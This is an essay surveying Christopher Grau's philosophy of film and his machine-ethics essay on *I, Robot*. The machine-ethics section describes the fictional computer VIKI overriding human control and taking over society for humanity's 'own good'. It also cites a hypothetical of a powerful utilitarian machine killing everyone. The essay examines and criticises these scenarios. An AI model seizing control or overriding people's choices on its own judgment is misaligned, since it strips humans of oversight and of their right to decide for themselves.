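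Among the other contributors to the Routledge volume, Valerie Tiberius asks whether Joel would make the best decision about Clementine while bitter, with his memory wiped, or after hearing the tapes that tell him what happened. Troy Jollimore uses Nietzsche to argue that the ending is happy even if the couple are bound to repeat every mistake. David Reeve, Stephen White and George Toles also wrote chapters.

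### Loving a copy

The other film book, *Understanding Love*, which Grau edited with Susan Wolf, is broader. Its contributors come from several humanities disciplines and write about novels, plays and philosophical works as well as films. They discuss kinds of love including friendship, parental love and an author's love for her characters. PhilPeople lists the book under 2013, though some listings give 2014.

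Grau's chapter, *Love, Loss, and Identity in Solaris* (2013), is about Steven Soderbergh's 2002 film. In it, Chris Kelvin is a therapist whose wife, Rheya, killed herself after he walked out on her. He travels to a space station orbiting the planet Solaris, which creates a copy of her from his memories. He tricks the first copy into an escape pod and ejects it into space. When another arrives, he starts living with her as if she were his wife.

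The case differs from the swaps in Grau's other papers because the original is dead and the copy is imperfect. The copy knows only what Kelvin remembers, and she believes that she is suicidal because he remembers Rheya that way. Grau thinks it would be natural, and perhaps unavoidable, to feel deeply attracted to her, but he objects that Kelvin stops distinguishing between the two women. Kelvin disrespects them both, because if he really cared about them he would notice that Rheya isn't there and that the copy is someone else, with wishes of her own. He also wants the copy to forgive him for abandoning Rheya, which she is in no position to do.

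Grau asks readers to imagine someone they love treating a copy of them in this way. The example supports his claim that Kelvin wrongs Rheya, but it doesn't show that Kelvin should feel nothing for the copy. As far as this argument goes, he could love her as a new person if he admitted she was one.

At the end of *Solaris*, Kelvin appears to be back on Earth, reunited with Rheya. Grau argues that they are on the planet Solaris and that this Kelvin is probably a copy too. The planet has engulfed the station, where the original Kelvin seemed close to death, and a cut on Kelvin's finger now heals instantly, as the copies' injuries do. On this reading, the ending shows two new beings whose memories come from the dead Kelvin, rather than a man reunited with his wife.

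Parfit's views allow for a happier interpretation. Parfit imagines surgeons putting each half of your brain into a different body, and both patients waking up with your memories and character. You can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. But it seems odd to say that you have died when either half alone would have been enough for you to survive. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters. If he is right, it makes little difference whether the couple are copies, and Rheya's remark that they no longer have to think in terms of being alive or dead is good advice. Grau finds this reading worth considering but rejects it because he thinks Mark Johnston's criticisms of Parfit succeed. He cites those criticisms without explaining them, so the chapter gives a follower of Parfit little reason to change their mind.

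### Does *American History X* manipulate its audience?

In *American History X, Cinematic Manipulation, and Moral Conversion* (2010), Grau defends a film that several critics had called morally dangerous. Its main character, Derek, is a neo-Nazi who goes to prison for killing two Black men and gives up his racism there. Early scenes show him in slow motion and from low angles, in a style modeled partly on Leni Riefenstahl's Nazi propaganda films. Edward Norton, who played Derek, confirmed that the resemblance was deliberate. Critics complained that the film makes Nazism attractive and only pretends to disapprove of it at the end. Roger Ebert added that Derek argues forcefully for racism and nobody answers him properly.

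Grau replies that the film glamorizes Derek and not his beliefs. Viewers admire his courage and intelligence, then watch him murder a man with horrifying cruelty. They are shocked partly at themselves for having liked him, and this makes them care whether he changes. Grau contrasts this with *Romper Stomper*, a 1992 Australian film about skinheads. Its leader gives a speech about immigrants flooding the country, and soon afterwards a seemingly endless crowd of Vietnamese youths pours into a fight scene. Grau thinks these images support the racist's claim. He adds that neo-Nazis on internet forums liked *Romper Stomper* and tended to dismiss *American History X* as propaganda. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it fits his view.

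Grau considers the film's lack of anti-racist arguments a strength, because arguments rarely make people racist or cure them of racism. Derek changes over three years in prison. He discovers that the white supremacists there deal drugs, and some of them rape him. He becomes friends with Lamont, a Black prisoner who works with him in the laundry, and learns how unfair Lamont's sentence was. Grau follows the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who argues that people can change their minds rationally without deliberating, as the facts gradually dawn on them.

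This conflicts with the common idea that emotion undermines reason. Grau cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobe to a tumor and surgery. Elliot still scored average or better on intelligence tests but couldn't manage ordinary decisions. Damasio attributed this difficulty to Elliot's reduced emotional responses. The case suggests that people need emotion to make practical decisions. It doesn't show which emotional changes of mind are rational, and Grau agrees that emotions can also distort judgment.

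Grau therefore needs a way to tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation. Early in the article, he says the moral goals of *American History X* justify its seductive methods. He later refines this with a test from Noël Carroll, a philosopher of film, who objects to emotional appeals only when they encourage false beliefs or misdirect people's attention. By this test, a film could have an admirable purpose and still be manipulative. *Triumph of the Will*, Riefenstahl's film about a Nazi rally, fails because it spreads lies. Grau thinks *American History X* passes because it leads viewers to see that Derek's ideology is false. He admits the test needs a fuller defense. Applying it also requires knowing what audiences come to believe, and here he relies mostly on his own reading of the film.

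### Can a film make an argument?

One objection to using films in philosophy is that they can illustrate an argument but can't make one. A critic can say which of an argument's premises is false, whereas a film tells a story, and its makers decide how it turns out. For example, the writers of *Eternal Sunshine* could have made Lacuna's patients happy.

Grau accepts part of this. He says that *Eternal Sunshine* takes a philosophical position and doesn't merely raise questions, but that it contains no explicit argument and philosophers have to supply one. In a note, he responds to Thomas Wartenberg, who questioned whether a visual medium can even illustrate a philosophical claim but eventually allowed that a film can sometimes argue by presenting a thought experiment. Grau prefers to settle the matter one film at a time. He thinks *Eternal Sunshine* succeeds because viewers start out as confused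 as Joel, who doesn't know that his memory has been erased. They go through something like his experience instead of just hearing about it.

Others have made similar claims for other films. Kroustallis's *Film as Thought Experiment* (2012) argued that Mike Leigh's *Happy-Go-Lucky* supports a particular theory of happiness, and Grau published a response in 2015. But Grau isn't very interested in deciding what counts as "film as philosophy". In the Routledge introduction, he says he cares more that the essays show why the film is worth thinking about.

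Being fictional doesn't disqualify a film as a philosophical example, since Nozick's experience machine is fictional too. But films are seldom as tidy as the examples philosophers invent. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Joel finds out that Clementine erased him, so Grau has to invent a version in which Joel never knows. *Solaris* fits both Parfit's view and the opposite one, so it can't show which is right. It can make viewers feel Kelvin's temptation, because the copy on the screen looks exactly like his wife. Grau thinks this is one reason the story works better on film than on the page, but he also warns that viewers' trust in what they see can mislead them.

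His article on *American History X* points to a stronger answer. If Derek's experiences can rationally change his mind, then perhaps watching a film can do the same for viewers, giving them good reasons without making an argument. Grau uses this idea to defend the film against the charge of manipulation, but doesn't apply it to whether films can do philosophy.

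## How did Grau come to write on machine ethics, and what did he argue?

Grau produced three versions of his robot essay between 2005 and 2011, while machine ethics was becoming a field with its own meetings and publications. He doesn't say in the essay or his CV why he took up the subject, so one can only infer his motives from what else he was doing at the time.

### Three versions of the essay

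In 2004, the year *I, Robot* came out, Grau joined the American Philosophical Association's Committee on Philosophy and Computers. He was already teaching in Miami and working on *Philosophers Explore The Matrix*, which includes Driver's chapter on the moral standing of computer programs. At an association meeting in 2005, he helped present a prize to Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of artificial intelligence who had also written for the *Matrix* book. That July in Oxford, he gave "Corpses, Cabbages, and Criteria for Personhood", a commentary on Liao's theory of rights. An essay on a robot film would have let him combine these interests, but that is a guess.

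He presented the first version at a symposium that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in Arlington, Virginia, on November 4–6, 2005. Anderson and Anderson's *Robot Be Good* describes the symposium as the first international one on machine ethics. The AAAI (2005) contents page lists Grau's paper, subtitled "Robotic Utilitarians and Utilitarian Robots", alongside others on Asimov's laws of robotics, duty-based machine ethics and a proposed utilitarian robot.

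The second version, four pages long, appeared in the July/August 2006 special issue of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* on machine ethics. That December, Grau organized and chaired a session on the subject at the association's Eastern Division meeting. The participants were Jim Moor, Selmer Bringsjord, Michael and Susan Anderson, Colin Allen, J. Storrs Hall and Andrew Light. Moor, Hall and Susan Anderson also commented on the third version, a thirteen-page chapter in the Andersons' *Machine Ethics* (2011). An October 2009 draft of the chapter, with slightly different wording, is online.

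### A competent utilitarian

In the film, robots are supposed to obey three laws from Isaac Asimov's stories. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. VIKI, the computer that controls the robots, applies this law to humanity as a whole. It concludes that people are destroying themselves and that "some humans must be sacrificed" to save the rest, so it sends the robots to take over.

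Grau thinks VIKI sounds like a good utilitarian. The film gives viewers no reason to doubt the prediction that humanity is headed for disaster. The robots seriously hurt some people who resist, but viewers don't see them kill anyone during the takeover, and one robot says they are trying to avoid human losses. Yet the audience is meant to cheer for Del Spooner, the detective who fights them. So Grau asks why people shouldn't build a robot that applies utilitarianism accurately.

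In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) proposed a utilitarian household robot that would choose whichever action had the highest expected value for human health and safety. It would read its owner's heart rhythm and blood pressure from a wearable sensor, call an ambulance and offer an aspirin if it detected a heart attack, and mop the kitchen when nobody was likely to walk through. Critics had objected that no machine could work out every consequence of every action. Cloos answered that utilitarianism is a standard for which actions are right, and that the robot could use probabilities to decide what to do. The first Utilibot would look after only one person, so it would never have to harm one person to help several. Grau worries about robots that would do this, like the doctor who kills one patient and uses his organs to save others.

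VIKI is an imperfect example of a utilitarian, since it aims to protect humanity rather than maximize happiness. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe how an extremely powerful machine that took classical utilitarianism literally might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If its goal were only to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. VIKI's plan is moderate by comparison, since it leaves most people alive with lives of their own.

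Some viewers may object to VIKI's paternalism instead. Grau accepts that complaint, but he thinks paternalism usually offends largely because the people in charge don't have others' interests at heart, and nothing in the film suggests that VIKI is wrong about what people need. This underrates the complaint, because VIKI could be right about the danger and still not be the one who should decide. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, points out that even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose your next meal, you could justifiably want to choose it yourself.

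### Spooner and the girl

Spooner hates robots because one once rescued him from drowning and left a little girl to die. It calculated that he had a 45% chance of survival and she had 11%. Spooner thinks that 11% should have been enough reason to save her, and that a human being would have known this.

Grau first considers whether the robot simply did the sums badly. The girl had more years ahead of her, was probably capable of more joy than the grumpy Spooner, and may have had more people to mourn her. A gambler will sometimes back a long shot if the prize is big enough. Suppose that the robot can attempt only one rescue, and that whoever it leaves behind will die. If *G* is the total value of the girl's survival, including its value to her family, and *S* is the value of Spooner's, a utilitarian should try to save her only if:

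0.11 × *G* > 0.45 × *S*, or *G* / *S* > 0.45 / 0.11 ≈ 4.1

Her survival would have to be worth over 4.1 times as much as his. If she had 70 years left and he had 40, the difference in years would account for a factor of only 1.75. Each of her years would still have to contain more than 2.3 times as much value as each of his, including the effects on other people. Given these numbers, Grau is right to call this reading a stretch.

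Grau thinks Spooner's real complaint is that the robot calculated at all. Near the end of the film, the robot Sonny is about to help Spooner defeat VIKI when Spooner orders him to save Susan Calvin, a scientist Spooner has become attached to, instead. In both scenes, a decent person is supposed to save the girl or Calvin without stopping to compare outcomes.

### The integrity objection

Grau connects Spooner's complaint with an example from Bernard Williams. A man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he saves his wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to do so, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". His wife might reasonably have hoped the first thought would be enough.

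Michael Stocker similarly complained that moral theories of this kind split people's motives from their justifications. For example, a man visits a sick friend out of affection, but the theory justifies the visit by its contribution to the general good. In "Moral Saints", Susan Wolf argued that someone wholly devoted to morality would have to suppress the interests and attachments that make up a personal self. Grau groups these worries as the **integrity objection** that utilitarianism requires people to set aside the commitments that make them who they are.

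Grau says Williams was objecting to the utilitarian justification itself, so it is no answer to say that the husband needn't think like a utilitarian as long as his act has the best results. Even if the theory allows him to act from love, it does so only because such love is useful.

Peter Railton gave a more developed defense. On his view, a good consequentialist has whatever character does the most good over a lifetime, and for most people this will include deep personal attachments. Such a man saves his wife because he loves her. His commitment to the general good would lead him to change his way of life only if he came to believe he couldn't defend it morally. Grau calls this response extremely sophisticated but doesn't answer it. If Railton is right, the integrity objection is weaker against human utilitarians than Grau assumes, and robots have less of an advantage over people in this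 respect.

Williams's example also fits the first rescue badly. The robot had no personal tie to either Spooner or the girl, so its calculation didn't displace any natural motive. Grau isn't sure that Spooner's anger makes sense.

### Why a robot should perhaps not get a life

Grau doubts that the integrity objection matters much for robots, whatever its force against human utilitarians. A person already has a spouse, friends and projects that can conflict with moral demands. Designers largely decide whether a robot has anything comparable, and they can avoid the conflict by leaving such commitments out.

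Grau wants robots built without what he calls an **existential self**, a self that can ask whether its own life is meaningful. A being with such a self needs commitments, which can conflict with an impartial morality. Grau thinks it may be wrong to give a robot this kind of self and then require it to put the general good above everything it cares about. The same problem could arise for a robot that followed strict duties instead of utilitarianism.

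Here Grau disagrees with the computer scientist James Gips, who had rejected Asimov's laws as laws for slaves and unsuitable for "our magnificent robots". Grau replies that perhaps people shouldn't make robots so magnificent. He sees nothing wrong with building machines to serve us if they have no sentience, autonomy or existential self. If such a machine could do the job equally well, the ethical choice may be to avoid building a more humanlike one. He allows that there could still be indirect reasons to treat some robots well, because people who abuse lifelike machines may become more willing to abuse one another.

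Gips had also suggested that robots could become moral saints more easily than people. Grau agrees, provided that the robot doesn't have to suppress part of itself to become one. Moor made a similar point a few months after taking part in Grau's session. He asked why robots couldn't be "more like angels than us", and saw no reason to build them with the temptations and self-interest that people often have to overcome to act well.

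In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Joanna Bryson argues that slavery is the right metaphor for people's relationship with robot companions. She and Grau both treat the nature of robots as something people choose, and both think it would be better not to create machines to which people would owe very much. Grau's position is more conditional, because he allows that there could be compelling reasons to build a robot like Sonny and says that different moral standards would then apply.

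However, designers may not have this much control. Grau acknowledges in a note that some robots could develop unpredictably, which he considers a significant cause for concern, but he doesn't pursue the point. He also admits that it would be hard to tell whether a machine had an existential self. Without a test, designers who meant to leave one out couldn't be confident they had succeeded.

### The separateness of persons

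Removing the robot's inner conflict does not help the people it affects, so Grau turns to John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next month, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. But in the case of the doctor, the dead patient gets nothing from the five lives saved. The **separateness of persons** is the idea that gains to others do not make up for one person's loss.

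The surgeon violates the patient's rights whether the surgeon is a human or a machine. Grau therefore concludes that people should not build robots that treat humans as utilitarians would, even if the robots would be untroubled by it. He thinks such a machine would also be a bad adviser to people whose decisions affect others.

This conclusion doesn't justify Spooner's anger that the robot saved him instead of the girl. The robot could help only one of them and didn't use her to save him, so even someone who firmly believes in individual rights could choose the person with the better chance of surviving. VIKI's takeover is harder to classify, because if everyone would otherwise die, many of the people whose freedom it takes away would also benefit. Rawls's objection applies most clearly to anyone VIKI sacrifices for the others.

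Reducing Suffering's *machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* takes the opposite view. It argues that people affected by a powerful machine care about what happens, and have no more reason to care whether the machine has good intentions or follows rules than to care about the intentions of a thunderstorm. It also argues that rules against killing are hard to program because they depend on vague distinctions, such as the one between direct and indirect consequences.

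The thunderstorm comparison supports Grau's claim that a robot's inner life needn't trouble us, but it doesn't answer Rawls. The man who loses his organs objects to what happens to him, not to the surgeon's state of mind. The author's better answer is that the machine should satisfy preferences instead of maximizing pleasure. If nobody wants machines to harvest organs, such a machine won't do it. But the same essay allows some people's preferences to outweigh others', so the patient is safe only while the total favors him.

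### How robots might treat each other

Grau ends by suggesting that a theory that ignores the boundaries between individuals might suit machines like the film's robots, if they aren't individuals in the relevant sense. The robots work as a unit and give up individual members without hesitation. When they notice an intruder among them, they can identify it only as "one of us".

Grau uses "individual identity" to mean the kind of individuality that makes it wrong to sacrifice a being for the general good. Sonny seems to have it. Being able to operate alone isn't enough, since Grau's Roomba vacuum cleaner can do that. He mentions self-awareness, self-governance, responding to reasons, and free and responsible choice as possible criteria, but doesn't say which are required. He is confident only that a robot psychologically very similar to us would qualify.

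For sentient robots that don't qualify, he borrows a position that Robert Nozick called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On this view, one may sacrifice an animal for a greater total benefit, but not a person. Grau thinks merely sentient robots should have roughly the same status as most animals. Unlike animals, they might be able to calculate the consequences of their actions, so people could program them to treat each other according to utilitarian principles.

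| Kind of robot | Comparison | How Grau thinks others should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Not sentient | A hard drive | As a tool, with possible indirect reasons for restraint |
| Sentient, but without individual identity | Most animals | Its suffering counts, but a greater total benefit can justify sacrificing it |
| Has individual identity, but no existential self | Perhaps a great ape | Not on utilitarian lines |
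| Has an existential self | A human being | Not on utilitarian lines, and it may be wrong to make it act as an impartial utilitarian |

Utilitarianism has problems even when applied only to animals. Suppose that torturing one dog would cause it 100 units of suffering but spare 1,000 other dogs one unit each. Torture would then reduce the total suffering, so a utilitarian would favor it. Frances Kamm argued that most people would still think it wrong to inflict great suffering on one animal to spare many others something slight. Grau is inclined to agree, and Nozick didn't fully accept utilitarianism for animals either. Grau settles for the weaker claim that the ethics appropriate for most animals is closer to utilitarianism than the ethics appropriate for humans, because sacrificing one animal to save many seems much less offensive than sacrificing one person.

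Tom Regan rejected even this, arguing in *The Case for Animal Rights* that many animals have rights because they have desires, memories and a welfare of their own, and that nobody may treat them as mere containers for pleasure and pain. Grau cites Regan's contrasting view but doesn't argue against it. If Regan is right, a sentient robot with desires and memories could have rights without meeting any of the more demanding criteria Grau suggests.

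Grau's use of Rawls also has a problem. The dead patient isn't compensated, because the people who benefit are other people, and this seems just as true of two dogs, or of two robots that can feel pain. Acting as a team doesn't merge their experiences. Metzinger (2013) notes that people typically assume a conscious machine would have a first-person perspective, with some form of self-consciousness and a subject of its own. Sentience as Grau understands it doesn't require self-consciousness, so he can deny that his robots have a self in any richer sense. But he then needs to explain why the richer sense is the one that matters when one individual suffers for another's benefit.

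Grau's robots might also be too sophisticated for the category he puts them in. A machine that treats others according to moral principles arguably recognizes and responds to reasons, which is one of his possible criteria for individual identity. If so, a robot's ability to act as a utilitarian could make it wrong to treat the robot as a utilitarian would. Grau could reply that calculating outcomes is a much less demanding kind of rationality than the autonomy Kant had in mind, a distinction he draws elsewhere in the essay. But this reply would help only if he settled on the more demanding criterion.

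Reducing Suffering raises a general objection to lines of this kind. Two almost identical creatures get very different treatment if one falls just below the threshold and the other just above it. The author proposes a continuous scale of moral standing. Grau had a similar complaint about Liao's theory, on which a single gene could decide whether a child had rights. Grau allows for intermediate cases such as great apes, but his argument still needs a point at which sacrifice stops being acceptable.

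*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) bases duties to machines on agency instead of feeling. If a robot is an agent, lying to it merely for convenience would be wrong, even if it can't suffer. The paper expresses doubt that machines as people normally conceive them are similar enough to sentient beings for us to have any utilitarian duties toward them. Grau starts with sentience and adds protections for beings with a stronger sense of self, so a robot that reasons but feels nothing is a hard case for him. He says only that some general theory about producing good consequences might suit non-sentient robots.

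Even if utilitarianism were right for robots, someone would have to choose a version of it. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism*, point out that consequentialist theories differ on many questions where people's intuitions conflict. A designer would have to decide, for instance, whether a thousand slightly happy robots are better than ten very happy ones. Grau doesn't say which version he would use or how a robot should act when humans and other robots are both at risk, although on Nozick's scheme nobody could sacrifice a human to benefit robots.

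### Reception

Few writers seem to have discussed the essay in detail. Muehlhauser and Helm cite at least four other articles from the 2006 special issue but not Grau's, even though they discuss utilitarian machines at length. Reducing Suffering cites several chapters from the 2011 book without mentioning his.

His closing question was also peripheral to the field. The abstract of *Machine Ethics*, an early overview, defines the subject as ensuring that machines behave acceptably toward human users, "and perhaps other machines as well". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) explicitly sets aside morality between machines. Grau gave a talk on *Blade Runner* and personhood in 2008 and commented on a paper called "Replicant Love" in 2014, but his CV lists no publication on robots after the 2011 chapter.
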